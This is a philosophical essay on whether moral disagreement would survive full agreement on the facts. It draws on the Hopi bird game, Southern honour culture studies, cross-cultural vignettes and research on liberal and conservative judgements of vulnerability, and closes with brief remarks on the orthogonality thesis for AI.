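Brandt studied the Hopi, a Native American people of the American southwest, and published the results in 1954. In his best-known example, Hopi children sometimes caught birds, kept them as "pets" tied to a string, and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. One informant told him, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this."

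Brandt tried hard to find a belief that would explain why the Hopi tolerated this game, and found none. Someone who thought that birds feel nothing could watch it calmly without lacking sympathy, but Brandt's informants did not think that animals are incapable of feeling pain. Nor did they believe that animals that suffer get a reward in an afterlife, which might have made the suffering seem worthwhile. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

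Many people would call the game cruel. Suppose a Hopi man agreed that the bird was in pain but denied that the game was cruel. On Elstein and Hurka's kind of analysis, he could share our concept of cruelty but disagree with us about how much concern a bird's pain calls for. He would also be an intelligent person who saw nothing wrong with the game, so knowing about the bird's pain would not have been enough to make him object.

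The example is less conclusive than it looks. Brandt could check only the beliefs he thought of, and someone who accepts that birds feel pain may still think they feel it dimly. Parents also put up with behaviour they dislike, so those who didn't object may still have minded. Many white Americans at the time shot deer for sport and boiled lobsters alive, so the two groups may have differed less about animal suffering in general than about which animals to spare. John Ladd, another philosopher, did similar fieldwork among the Navaho, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* describes his conclusions about disagreement as somewhat more optimistic than Brandt's.

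In 1997 the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objected to the whole method. She argued that everything people do and say has a meaning specific to their culture, so we cannot be certain that people from two cultures who seem to disagree are talking about the same thing. A foreign visitor who saw rich English parents send their children away to school at eight might report that the parents don't mind making them miserable. The parents would say they were giving their children a good start in life. Moody-Adams thinks this difficulty is "insuperable" for anyone who claims to have found an intractable disagreement between cultures.

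John Doris, Stephen Stich and two colleagues reply in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that careful observation and interviews can overcome the difficulty. They add that if nothing could overcome it, nobody could use evidence from other cultures to show that people agree, either. Their reply seems right, because the visitor could find out what the parents think by asking them. Brandt, unlike McDowell's outsider, tried to understand the community he observed. Still, the objection is a good reason to distrust a conclusion that rests on a single custom and a few remarks about it.

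### Honour in the American South

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argue that white men in the American South have inherited a "culture of honour", in which a man must answer an insult with force or lose his standing. They trace this culture to the many early settlers who came from herding communities on the fringes of Britain. Herds are much easier to steal than land, and there was little law to stop thieves, so a herdsman needed a reputation for retaliating. In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues cite a writer who claimed in 1934 that juries in much of the South would not convict a killer of murder if his victim had insulted him and ignored a warning to take the insult back.

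*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) raises four objections to the theory that honour norms developed to deter aggressors. But southerners may hold these norms today whatever their origin, and Nisbett and Cohen have several kinds of evidence that they do. The homicide rate among white men is higher in the South than in the North, but only for killings that arise from arguments, not for those committed during a robbery or another crime. In surveys, southern white men were no more likely than others to endorse violence in general. But they were more likely to approve of a man who punched a drunken stranger for bumping into him and his wife, and to say that someone who failed to fight back was "not much of a man".

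Nisbett and Cohen also sent letters to hundreds of employers, supposedly from a hardworking man of 27 who was looking for a job. In one version he admitted to a conviction for manslaughter. A man had told a bar full of people that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed at the applicant and challenged him to step outside. The man died in the fight that followed. In the other version, the applicant had stolen a car when his family needed money. The researchers compared 112 replies. Southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. One southerner wrote that "anyone could probably be in the situation you were in". *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor* reports that western companies also responded with more understanding than northern ones.

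Cohen and colleagues ran their laboratory experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan. An assistant bumped into some of the students as they walked down a corridor and called them an "asshole". The others walked down the same corridor without being insulted. In the first experiment, with 83 students, the students then finished a story in which a man tries to kiss someone else's fiancée at a party. In the second, with 173, the researchers measured changes in two hormones in the students' saliva: cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression.

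| Result | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat of injury | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

In the third experiment, with 148 students, a man weighing 250 pounds then walked straight at the participant down a passage with room for only one of them. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was 108 inches away on average, while insulted southerners waited until he was 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to when northerners stepped aside.

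Many other measures showed no difference. Insulted southerners did not see more anger in photographs of faces, volunteer for stronger electric shocks or boast more on a questionnaire about drinking and fast driving. In the first experiment they looked angrier and less amused than northerners, but observers' ratings in the later experiments gave weak and inconsistent results. The researchers suggest that this was because participants had to chew gum and keep quiet. The southerners were unusual in having left home for a northern university, and most came from well-off families. Cohen and colleagues suspect that a more typical sample would have shown larger differences.

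The letters and surveys are better evidence of moral disagreement than the laboratory experiments, because a rise in cortisol doesn't show what a man thinks is right. He may be furious about an insult and still think it would be wrong to hit anyone. The experiments do help to show that the survey answers were sincere.

### Would the difference survive full information?

Doris and Stich (2005) urged philosophers to use systematic research to answer the empirical questions that ethical theories often take for granted. One of these is whether Boyd is right that agreement on nonmoral facts would eliminate almost all disagreement about ordinary moral issues. Together with Alexandra Plakias, they argue that the dispute about honour is a counterexample, because none of the usual explanations for moral disagreement fits it:

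- Self-interest doesn't explain it, since the employers had nothing obvious to gain by excusing a stranger.
- Irrationality doesn't explain it, since there is no evidence that southerners reason badly, apart from the attitudes in dispute.
- Ignorance doesn't seem to explain it, since northerners and southerners would presumably agree about what happened in the bar and that "asshole" is an insult.

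Some southerners might change their minds if they vividly understood how many deaths the code of honour causes, but others might say that death is better than dishonour. Doris and his colleagues think it is up to the realist to show that southerners would change their minds. They add that northern and southern Americans have much in common, so if they would not come to agree, peoples with less in common probably would not either.

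Cohen and colleagues' third experiment suggests a factual disagreement that this argument leaves out. Southerners whom the assistant insulted in front of a witness were more likely to believe that the witness thought them less manly, while northerners hardly changed their estimates. That belief can be true or false, and it may often be true in a small southern town and false in a Michigan corridor. If one man would lose his friends' respect by ignoring an insult and another would not, people who judge the two men differently may be applying the same principle to different circumstances.

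The notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reject a similar explanation because northerners and southerners now live in similar economic conditions. But people with similar incomes can have very different neighbours. The disagreement may still be partly moral, since someone can accept that a man will lose his friends' respect but deny that this entitles him to hit anybody. Researchers could test this by asking people how much respect the man would lose and comparing northerners and southerners who gave the same answer.

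Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser doubt that the two groups really disagree morally. They think both disapprove of violence after an insult, and northerners only disapprove more strongly. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, mentions a related suggestion, that southerners may just be more willing to forgive. This fits the letters well, because an employer can think a killing was wrong and still believe the killer deserves a job. It fits the surveys less well, because people who call a man "not much of a man" for refusing to fight are blaming him for avoiding violence, rather than forgiving someone for committing it.

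Fitzpatrick's own reply would apply even if the disagreement were real. It draws on a theory that Stich himself developed with Chandra Sripada, in which children unconsciously absorb the norms of the people around them. As adults, they apply these norms quickly and automatically, and seldom examine them. Realists do not claim that such automatic judgements will converge, and many expect agreement only among people who use "reflective equilibrium", a method of adjusting one's principles, one's judgements about particular cases and one's other beliefs until they all fit together. Nisbett and Cohen's participants had probably never done this with their views about honour, so their disagreement does not show whether they would still disagree if they did.

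Stich argued that the method would mostly tidy up whatever norms people began with, leaving a southerner with a more consistent code of honour. Fitzpatrick answers that coherence demands much more than avoiding contradictions, and might require people to revise their inherited views a great deal. But he thinks nobody has described the method precisely enough to tell which of them is right. He also points out that the theory is awkward for realists, because if people absorb their norms without reflection, widespread moral agreement may show only that they absorbed similar norms.

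If Stich is right about people, the same is probably true of machines. A paperclip maximiser that made its beliefs and goals more coherent would pursue paperclips more consistently. If Fitzpatrick's realists are right, people's moral views will converge because they begin as principles that conflict with one another and with the facts. But a machine with one simple goal would have much less to revise.

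### Honour as a thick concept

The word "honourable" describes conduct as well as praising it, so it expresses a thick concept. "Insult" seems to express one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants that this makes it very difficult to say how much of the dispute about honour is factual. Doris and his colleagues think this difficulty doesn't help the realist, who needs to separate factual disagreement from moral disagreement to blame the dispute on the facts. But they need to separate the two as well, because they claim that northerners and southerners agree about the facts and differ in their values.

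They can do this without settling whether thick concepts are separable. We can describe what happened in the bar without any thick concept. A man said in front of others that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed, and asked the applicant to step outside. McDowell could accept this, since shapelessness does not rule out a neutral description of a single case. A northerner and a southerner could both accept the description and still disagree about whether the applicant should have gone outside.

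A critic of the orthogonality thesis might say that the northerner is missing the fact that it would have been dishonourable to stay in the bar. The southerner may likewise be missing the fact that it was brutal to fight a man over a taunt. But each could learn the other's concept, as Williams's observer does. The northerner would then know exactly what a southerner calls dishonourable and might still think that the applicant should have stayed in the bar.

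### The same story in different places

Researchers have more control over the facts when they ask people from different cultures about the same imaginary case. Doris and his colleagues describe an unpublished study by Peng and others, in which Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and kill many people. The authorities do not know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right.

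The researchers also asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering, and the two groups gave similar answers. The study is better evidence than most because the researchers tested directly for factual disagreement, but they asked only a few questions, so they may have missed some. For example, an American may have suspected that the truth would come out and cause a worse riot. Fitzpatrick also finds some moral agreement between the groups. The Chinese students tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment, which suggests they too thought something bad had happened to him. Both groups may value individual liberty and social harmony but weigh them differently. Even so, people who knew all the facts could go on weighing these values differently, as Carla does in the argument about the death penalty.

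Fraser and Hauser prefer an example from Mexico. In 2010 Linda Abarbanell and Hauser reported that rural Mayan people in the state of Chiapas judged causing harm by acting to be no worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. Mayans in a nearby city and Western internet users thought acting was substantially worse. Since the harm was the same in each case, people could not be disagreeing about how bad the result was. The difference between rural and urban Mayans also suggests that way of life matters more here than ancestry. Perhaps villagers who depend on one another every day expect more help from one another, so a neighbour who does nothing has failed to do what they expected of him. City people might then judge him just as harshly if they lived in the village.

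H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) studied how far people's judgements of an act depended on whether the agent had intended it, in eight small traditional societies and two Western ones. Intention had a major effect in some societies, including both Western ones, and little or no effect in others. The difference is striking because many Western philosophers would find it hard to imagine a morality that treated an accident like an assault. But it is not clear that a difference in values explains it. If villagers think nobody can reliably tell what another person intended, they may ignore intentions for the same reason a court ignores rumours. In a comment under Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), Barrett accepts that many criticisms of the study are "well-taken".

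### How much these cases can show

One well-documented case would be enough to show that moral disagreement can persist when people agree on the facts, but it would not refute Boyd, whose claim allows for exceptions. To test that claim, researchers would need to estimate what proportion of moral disputes depend on disputed facts, and they cannot do that from a handful of cases. Brandt's example concerns one game among one people, and Nisbett and Cohen studied one kind of violence in one country. Barrett and colleagues covered ten societies, but asked about a single feature of moral judgement. Philosophers have also chosen these cases because they look like deep disagreements, so they are poor evidence of how common such disagreements are.

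Fitzpatrick complains that Doris and his colleagues discuss only research on disagreement, and he mentions work by John Mikhail that found striking similarities between cultures in their norms about physical assault. *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity* goes further and argues, following Hume, that shared principles of human nature could explain every case sceptics have found. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, also thinks there is little moral disagreement, but counts this as evidence against moral realism. He argues that if moral facts were independent of human minds, we should expect people to disagree about them a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement, revised in March 2026, suggests that any confident estimate of how much disagreement is radical may be premature.

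This uncertainty matters more to critics of the orthogonality thesis than to its defenders, because critics who expect knowledge to lead machines to the views that informed humans share must assume that such views exist. If a machine trained on letters from both northern and southern employers came to care about people roughly as those employers do, it might learn everything about bar fights and still have to choose between two opinions of the applicant.

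## Surveys and experiments on political disagreement

American liberals and conservatives disagree about abortion, immigration and the police, and each side often suspects the other of having bad values. Some psychologists think the two sides have much the same values and differ mainly over who is likely to get hurt. Suppose they are right, and evidence could settle that question. Knowledge might then lead people within one country to agree, even if the field studies leave it doubtful that people from different cultures would.

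### Five foundations or one

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, is the best-known account of political disagreement as a difference in values. On this theory, people evolved separate intuitive responses to several recurring problems, such as protecting children, cooperating with partners and avoiding disease. These responses are the foundations of morality, and the usual list has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Everyone has all five, but upbringing and culture lead people to weight them differently. Liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives rely on all five more evenly.

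Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to their moral thinking, such as whether someone did something disgusting, and how much they agree with statements such as "respect for authority is something all children need to learn". If moral foundations theory is right, a liberal and a conservative could agree on every fact about a flag burning and still disagree about whether it was wrong, because the conservative cares more about loyalty.

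In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017), Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defend a rival theory that bases moral judgment on harm alone. They argue that people judge an act by comparing it with a mental template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The more closely the act resembles the template, the worse it seems. A company boss who burns a child alive fits the template perfectly, while a teething baby who bites a prizefighter's hand hardly fits it at all. On this theory, people who disagree about flag burning disagree about whether it harms anyone or anything.

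### Which of two acts is worse?

If liberals and conservatives had very different moral intuitions, we would expect them to disagree about which acts are worse. In February 2022, researchers tested this with 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States, chosen to represent each country. The researchers used 74 short descriptions of acts, each violating one of the five foundations. Every participant saw six pairs of acts and said which act in each pair was worse, or that the two were about equally bad. In one pair, a man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another man punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

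The researchers then estimated how bad each political group considered each act, and correlated these estimates between groups. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates for two groups rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that the estimates for one group did not help predict those for the other. In April 2023 they repeated the exercise with 2,321 Americans, who compared statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire instead of particular acts.

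| Groups compared | Acts, UK | Acts, US | Questionnaire statements, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

So people who disagree about which principles matter most still largely agree about which acts are worse. (The British figure of 0.63 is very uncertain, because fewer than one Briton in twenty placed themselves at either extreme.) One explanation is that an abstract principle leaves people to supply their own facts. When asked about disrespect for authority, one person may imagine a child being rude to a parent, while another imagines a soldier refusing an order.

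This is good evidence that people share many moral judgements, but the researchers deliberately kept politics out of the descriptions. They did so because people may take their views on a subject like abortion from their party, in which case a disagreement about abortion would reveal little about their intuitions. But this also excluded the subjects on which deep disagreement is most likely. The experiment is therefore biased towards agreement, whereas philosophers looking for moral disagreement choose cases where it looks deep, like the Hopi boys' treatment of birds. People can also put acts in the same order and still disagree about how to respond to them. Two parents may agree that lying is worse than swearing, though one punishes both and the other punishes neither.

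### Twelve studies of vulnerability

Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) studied the contested subjects themselves in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*. From twelve studies with more than 6,000 Americans, they concluded that liberals and conservatives disagree because they make different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable. An earlier version of the paper, *Moral Disagreement across Politics* by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, gives detailed figures for most of the studies.

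To measure these assumptions, the researchers asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they thought someone or something was "especially vulnerable" to being harmed, to mistreatment and to victimization. The average of the three answers was the vulnerability rating. In a pilot study with 139 people, an orphan girl averaged 4.13 and the chief executive of a very large company 1.85.

Most of the later studies used twelve targets in four groups. These are the results from an online sample of 932 people and a national sample of 1,832 religious people. A negative correlation means conservatives gave lower ratings than liberals.

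| Group | Targets | Average rating (online, national) | Correlation with conservatism (online, national) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Rainforests, coral reefs, the Earth | 4.06, 3.77 | −0.36, −0.25 |
| The "othered" | Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | 3.87, 3.64 | −0.47, −0.41 |
| The powerful | Authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders | 2.45, 2.72 | 0.29, 0.15 |
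| The divine | God, Jesus, the Bible | 1.78, 2.46 | 0.26, 0.08 |

Politics accounts for at most about 22 per cent of the variation in the ratings, since the strongest of these correlations is −0.47 (which squares to 0.22). People with the same politics also disagree a good deal about who is vulnerable. The two sides put the groups in much the same order. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, reports that people at both political extremes considered immigrants and transgender people more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives, though the gap was huge for liberals and small for conservatives.

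The ratings also predicted moral judgements. In a study of 400 people, those who rated gay people as more vulnerable were more likely to condemn a florist who refused to work on a gay couple's wedding, and those who rated the Bible as more vulnerable were more likely to condemn a gallery that let visitors scrawl on a copy. The ratings also predicted which charities 186 people would choose to support, although some of those results were too uncertain to be strong evidence. When people repeated the ratings a week later, their answers hardly changed.

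Womick and colleagues wanted to rule out that people make up beliefs about vulnerability afterwards to justify their moral views, so they gave 278 people a quicker test. A word such as "rainforest" flashed on a screen, followed by a Chinese character, and participants guessed whether the character meant something vulnerable. They were supposed to ignore the word, but it influenced their guesses, which correlated with their considered ratings at between 0.31 and 0.45. This shows that the ratings partly reflect quick reactions, but not where those reactions come from, and quick reactions can still be biased.

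The published paper adds a direct comparison with moral foundations theory. According to Dolan, 484 people gave their opinions on eight issues, including transgender rights and health insurance regulation, and answered questions on both vulnerability and moral foundations. Vulnerability ratings helped predict their opinions even when the researchers controlled for moral foundations, and were much better predictors than moral foundations on issues involving the environment and marginalized groups. Womick and colleagues say vulnerability ratings "usually" explain the link between politics and moral judgement better than moral foundations do.

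Moral foundations still correlate strongly with politics. In the sample of 932, the questionnaire's combined score for loyalty, authority and purity correlated with conservatism at 0.56, more strongly than any of the vulnerability ratings did. Womick and colleagues reply that the questionnaire explains moral views with other moral views. For example, it measures people's concern for purity by asking for their opinions about sex and religion, so the answers naturally predict those same opinions. They argue that beliefs about vulnerability are not themselves moral, so these beliefs can explain moral disagreement without circularity.

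### The chief executive and the homeless man

The studies described so far show only that beliefs and moral judgements are correlated. In a further experiment, Womick and colleagues tried to change participants' beliefs. They told 506 people about Nicole, the chief executive of an investment bank, who is walking to her car at dusk after working late. James, a homeless man standing at the entrance to the garage, asks her for money, and she hurries past. One group then wrote a few sentences about how the chief executive might be vulnerable to harm and mistreatment, a second group did the same for the homeless man, and a third wrote nothing. All three groups then judged Nicole's behaviour.

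| What participants wrote about | Vulnerability of chief executives (1–5) | How wrong Nicole's behaviour was (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | 2.71 | 3.85 |
| The homeless man | 2.23 | 4.38 |
| Nothing | 2.40 | 4.34 |

Thinking about the chief executive's vulnerability made people judge her about half a point less harshly. Dolan says that thinking about the homeless man's vulnerability made the chief executive's behaviour seem significantly worse, but the figures in the earlier version of the paper show no real difference between people who did this and people who wrote nothing. This may be because people already considered homeless people very vulnerable, so their view had little room to change.

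The experiment shows that a few minutes' thought can change a moral judgement, but the change may have come from giving Nicole an excuse. Anyone who had just written about the dangers facing a rich woman alone in a dark garage would find it easy to understand why she hurried. Participants may also have just felt sorrier for Nicole, without learning or concluding anything about chief executives in general.

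### Is "vulnerable" a factual word?

Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, says in the University at Buffalo press release *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) that political conflict may be easier to reduce by addressing people's perceptions of vulnerability than by trying to change their values, which "aren't that different to begin with". Her conclusion follows only if judgements of vulnerability are free of values.

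Some of the survey answers could be factual mistakes. Someone could be badly wrong about how many state troopers out of every thousand will be assaulted this year, which is a factual question. But two of the three survey questions were about mistreatment and victimization, and to mistreat someone is to treat them wrongly. Womick and colleagues describe the three terms as ways of saying that someone "suffers from being treated unjustly".

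Suppose protesters shout insults at a trooper for an hour. A liberal and a conservative might agree about how often this happens and how much it upsets him, but the conservative calls it mistreatment and the liberal calls it a fair response to how the police behave. The conservative will then rate troopers as more vulnerable, even though the two agree on all the facts. "Mistreatment" here fits Elstein and Hurka's analysis of thick concepts, in which the description itself contains a judgement about right and wrong.

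"Victim" is similar. Niemi and Young (2016) recall that in the 1940s and 1950s many people believed that victims bring their misfortune on themselves ("victim precipitation"). Someone who held this view could know exactly what had happened to a woman and still hesitate to call her a victim, because he thought she was partly to blame.

Womick and colleagues argue that beliefs about vulnerability are not intrinsically moral, since there is nothing evil about children being easy to hurt. Being vulnerable isn't wrong, but people may still need moral views to decide who is vulnerable to mistreatment. If they do, the complaint about moral foundations theory also applies to its rival. Researchers who predict condemnation of detaining immigrants from the belief that immigrants are easily mistreated would then be partly predicting one moral view from another.

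In a study with 396 people, two sacred objects, the American flag and the Bible, averaged 2.38 for vulnerability, while a frying pan and a block of concrete averaged 1.36. Participants also rated how far each thing was alive or had a mind. The flag and the Bible scored 1.40, hardly more than the pan and the concrete, at 1.06. Conservatives rated the sacred objects as somewhat more alive, but this accounted for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing them as vulnerable. Womick and colleagues conclude that people see real vulnerability in these objects. It seems more likely that many participants meant that a flag deserves respect and that some people don't show it any.

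Researchers could find out how much this matters by asking questions with checkable answers, such as how many troopers or immigrants will need hospital treatment after an attack this year. If the two sides gave different answers, and those answers predicted their moral judgements as accurately as the vulnerability ratings do, the case that the disagreement is factual would be much stronger.

### Beliefs that suit a side

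Even a purely factual belief may result from a moral view. Murdock, a writer for the University of California, quotes the psychologist Peter Ditto's observation that people who think the death penalty is wrong also tend to think it doesn't deter crime. There is no obvious reason why these beliefs should go together, since a punishment could be wrong and still deter crime.

Liu and Ditto (*What Dilemma?*, 2013) argue that people avoid such uncomfortable combinations by adjusting their beliefs about an act's consequences to fit their view of the act itself. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* describes one of their studies, in which 1,567 visitors to a website about morality considered four issues, including capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of suspects. The more wrong people thought something was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. In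 another study, participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment was inherently right or inherently wrong. The essays contained no information about its benefits or drawbacks, but reading them changed what people believed about both.

Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, found a similar effect in an experiment with 1,863 Americans. It covered migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. One group of 375 people answered factual questions about these issues. Another group of 385 first said how far they agreed with related statements about how the world ought to be, then answered the same factual questions. Overall, the two groups gave almost identical answers. But when the researchers looked at left and right separately, they found that thinking about values had moved people's factual beliefs towards the average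 for their own political camp, even though nobody had received any new information.

Money had no such effect. Some participants knew they would soon have a chance to donate to a charity connected with each issue, which gave them a reason to believe whatever would excuse them from paying, but they did not change their answers. Barron and colleagues can measure only the extra influence of being reminded of one's values. People who had no reminder may already have been fitting their beliefs to their values, so the total influence of values could be much larger.

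People adjust their moral principles, as well as their factual beliefs, to fit the conclusions they prefer. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes a study in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save a hundred people. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice a white man for members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra than a black man for members of the New York Philharmonic, and those who refused appealed to the principle that killing is never justified. Conservatives were more even-handed about this case, but in another study they were more forgiving of civilian deaths when American forces caused them than when Iraqi forces did. So some political disagreements may come from people's sympathy with one group over another, rather than from different factual beliefs or basic values.

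Ringel and colleagues think that beliefs and moral views shape each other. The essay experiment and the experiment with the chief executive are each evidence for one direction of influence. The influence of values on beliefs is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that facts will end moral disputes, because it means that moral disagreement causes part of the factual disagreement. A perfectly rational inquirer would not have this problem, so evidence about how people's beliefs and values are related is a poor guide to what such an inquirer would conclude.

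Many people don't regard this influence as a fault. Cusimano and Lombrozo consider cases such as a friend accused of a crime, where loyalty favours one belief and the evidence another (*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, 2020). They found that people sometimes think we ought to hold the morally better belief, even when an impartial look at the evidence would not support it.

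### Correcting the facts

The most direct test is to correct someone's belief and see whether their moral view changes too. In 2019, the political scientists Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported seven such experiments, run over eleven years. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. When the researchers told participants the true figure, their estimates fell, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed. Perhaps people objected to something other than the number of immigrants. Correcting a belief about crime or wages might have had more effect.

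Often the correction doesn't get that far. Murdock describes a classic 1979 experiment in which Stanford researchers showed people studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. The studies used the same methods whether or not they found a deterrent effect, yet supporters and opponents each thought better of the research that agreed with them. Both sides also reported that reading the evidence had strengthened their existing views.

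Genetically modified food raises the same difficulty. In a survey by Sydney Scott and two colleagues, 71 per cent of opponents agreed that it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks. Scott's team took this to show that most opponents don't base their view on consequences. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. Perceived risk explained 24 per cent of the variation in support for regulation, while disgust explained 1 per cent. The link with risk was just as strong among people who said that risk made no difference to them. Gray and Schein suspect that these people couldn't really imagine modified food being safe, much as most of us can't imagine child prostitution having benefits.

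They may well be right that opponents are worried about harm. But they add that scientific evidence of safety is "irrelevant, because harm is a matter of perception". That protects their theory from the objection that people condemn harmless acts, while making it much less useful to anyone who expects information to bring agreement. If opponents still see harm whatever the studies find, they will keep disagreeing even though they share a value with everyone else.

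### How much of the disagreement is left

In the study of 400 people, vulnerability ratings account for, roughly estimated, slightly more than a third of the link between politics and moral judgement. Womick and colleagues measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers are spread. For scenarios that usually offend liberals, such as the detention of immigrants, people one unit more conservative saw the act as 0.47 units less immoral. Among people who gave the same vulnerability ratings, the difference was 0.29. For scenarios that usually offend conservatives, such as flag burning, the difference fell from 0.39 to 0.26.

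The true share could be larger, because three questions on a five-point scale are a crude measure and leave out many other relevant beliefs, such as whether detention discourages others from crossing the border. It could also be smaller, because some people may have chosen their beliefs to fit their judgements, and the questions about mistreatment partly ask for a moral judgement. Either way, someone who expects well-informed people and machines to converge on the same moral views needs a reason to think that the rest of the disagreement would disappear too.

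Even a much stronger statistical link would not supply that reason. Suppose that everyone who wanted a law against blasphemy believed that mockery hurts God, and that nobody else believed this. The link between belief and judgement would be perfect, but research on crime or health could not show which side was right. Abortion is an even harder case. Conservatives in these studies rated a four-week-old fetus as more vulnerable than liberals did, but two people can agree on everything in an embryology textbook and still disagree about whether something that has never had an experience can be a victim. That disagreement is about what counts as harm, and people's values may decide their answers.

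Learning the facts can also create disagreement. Imagine two neighbours who both oppose a new prison because they think it won't reduce crime. Then they learn from a reliable study that the prison would prevent two hundred burglaries a year, but that one more prisoner would probably kill himself each year. One of them now supports the prison and the other still opposes it. They had agreed only because they were both wrong about burglary.
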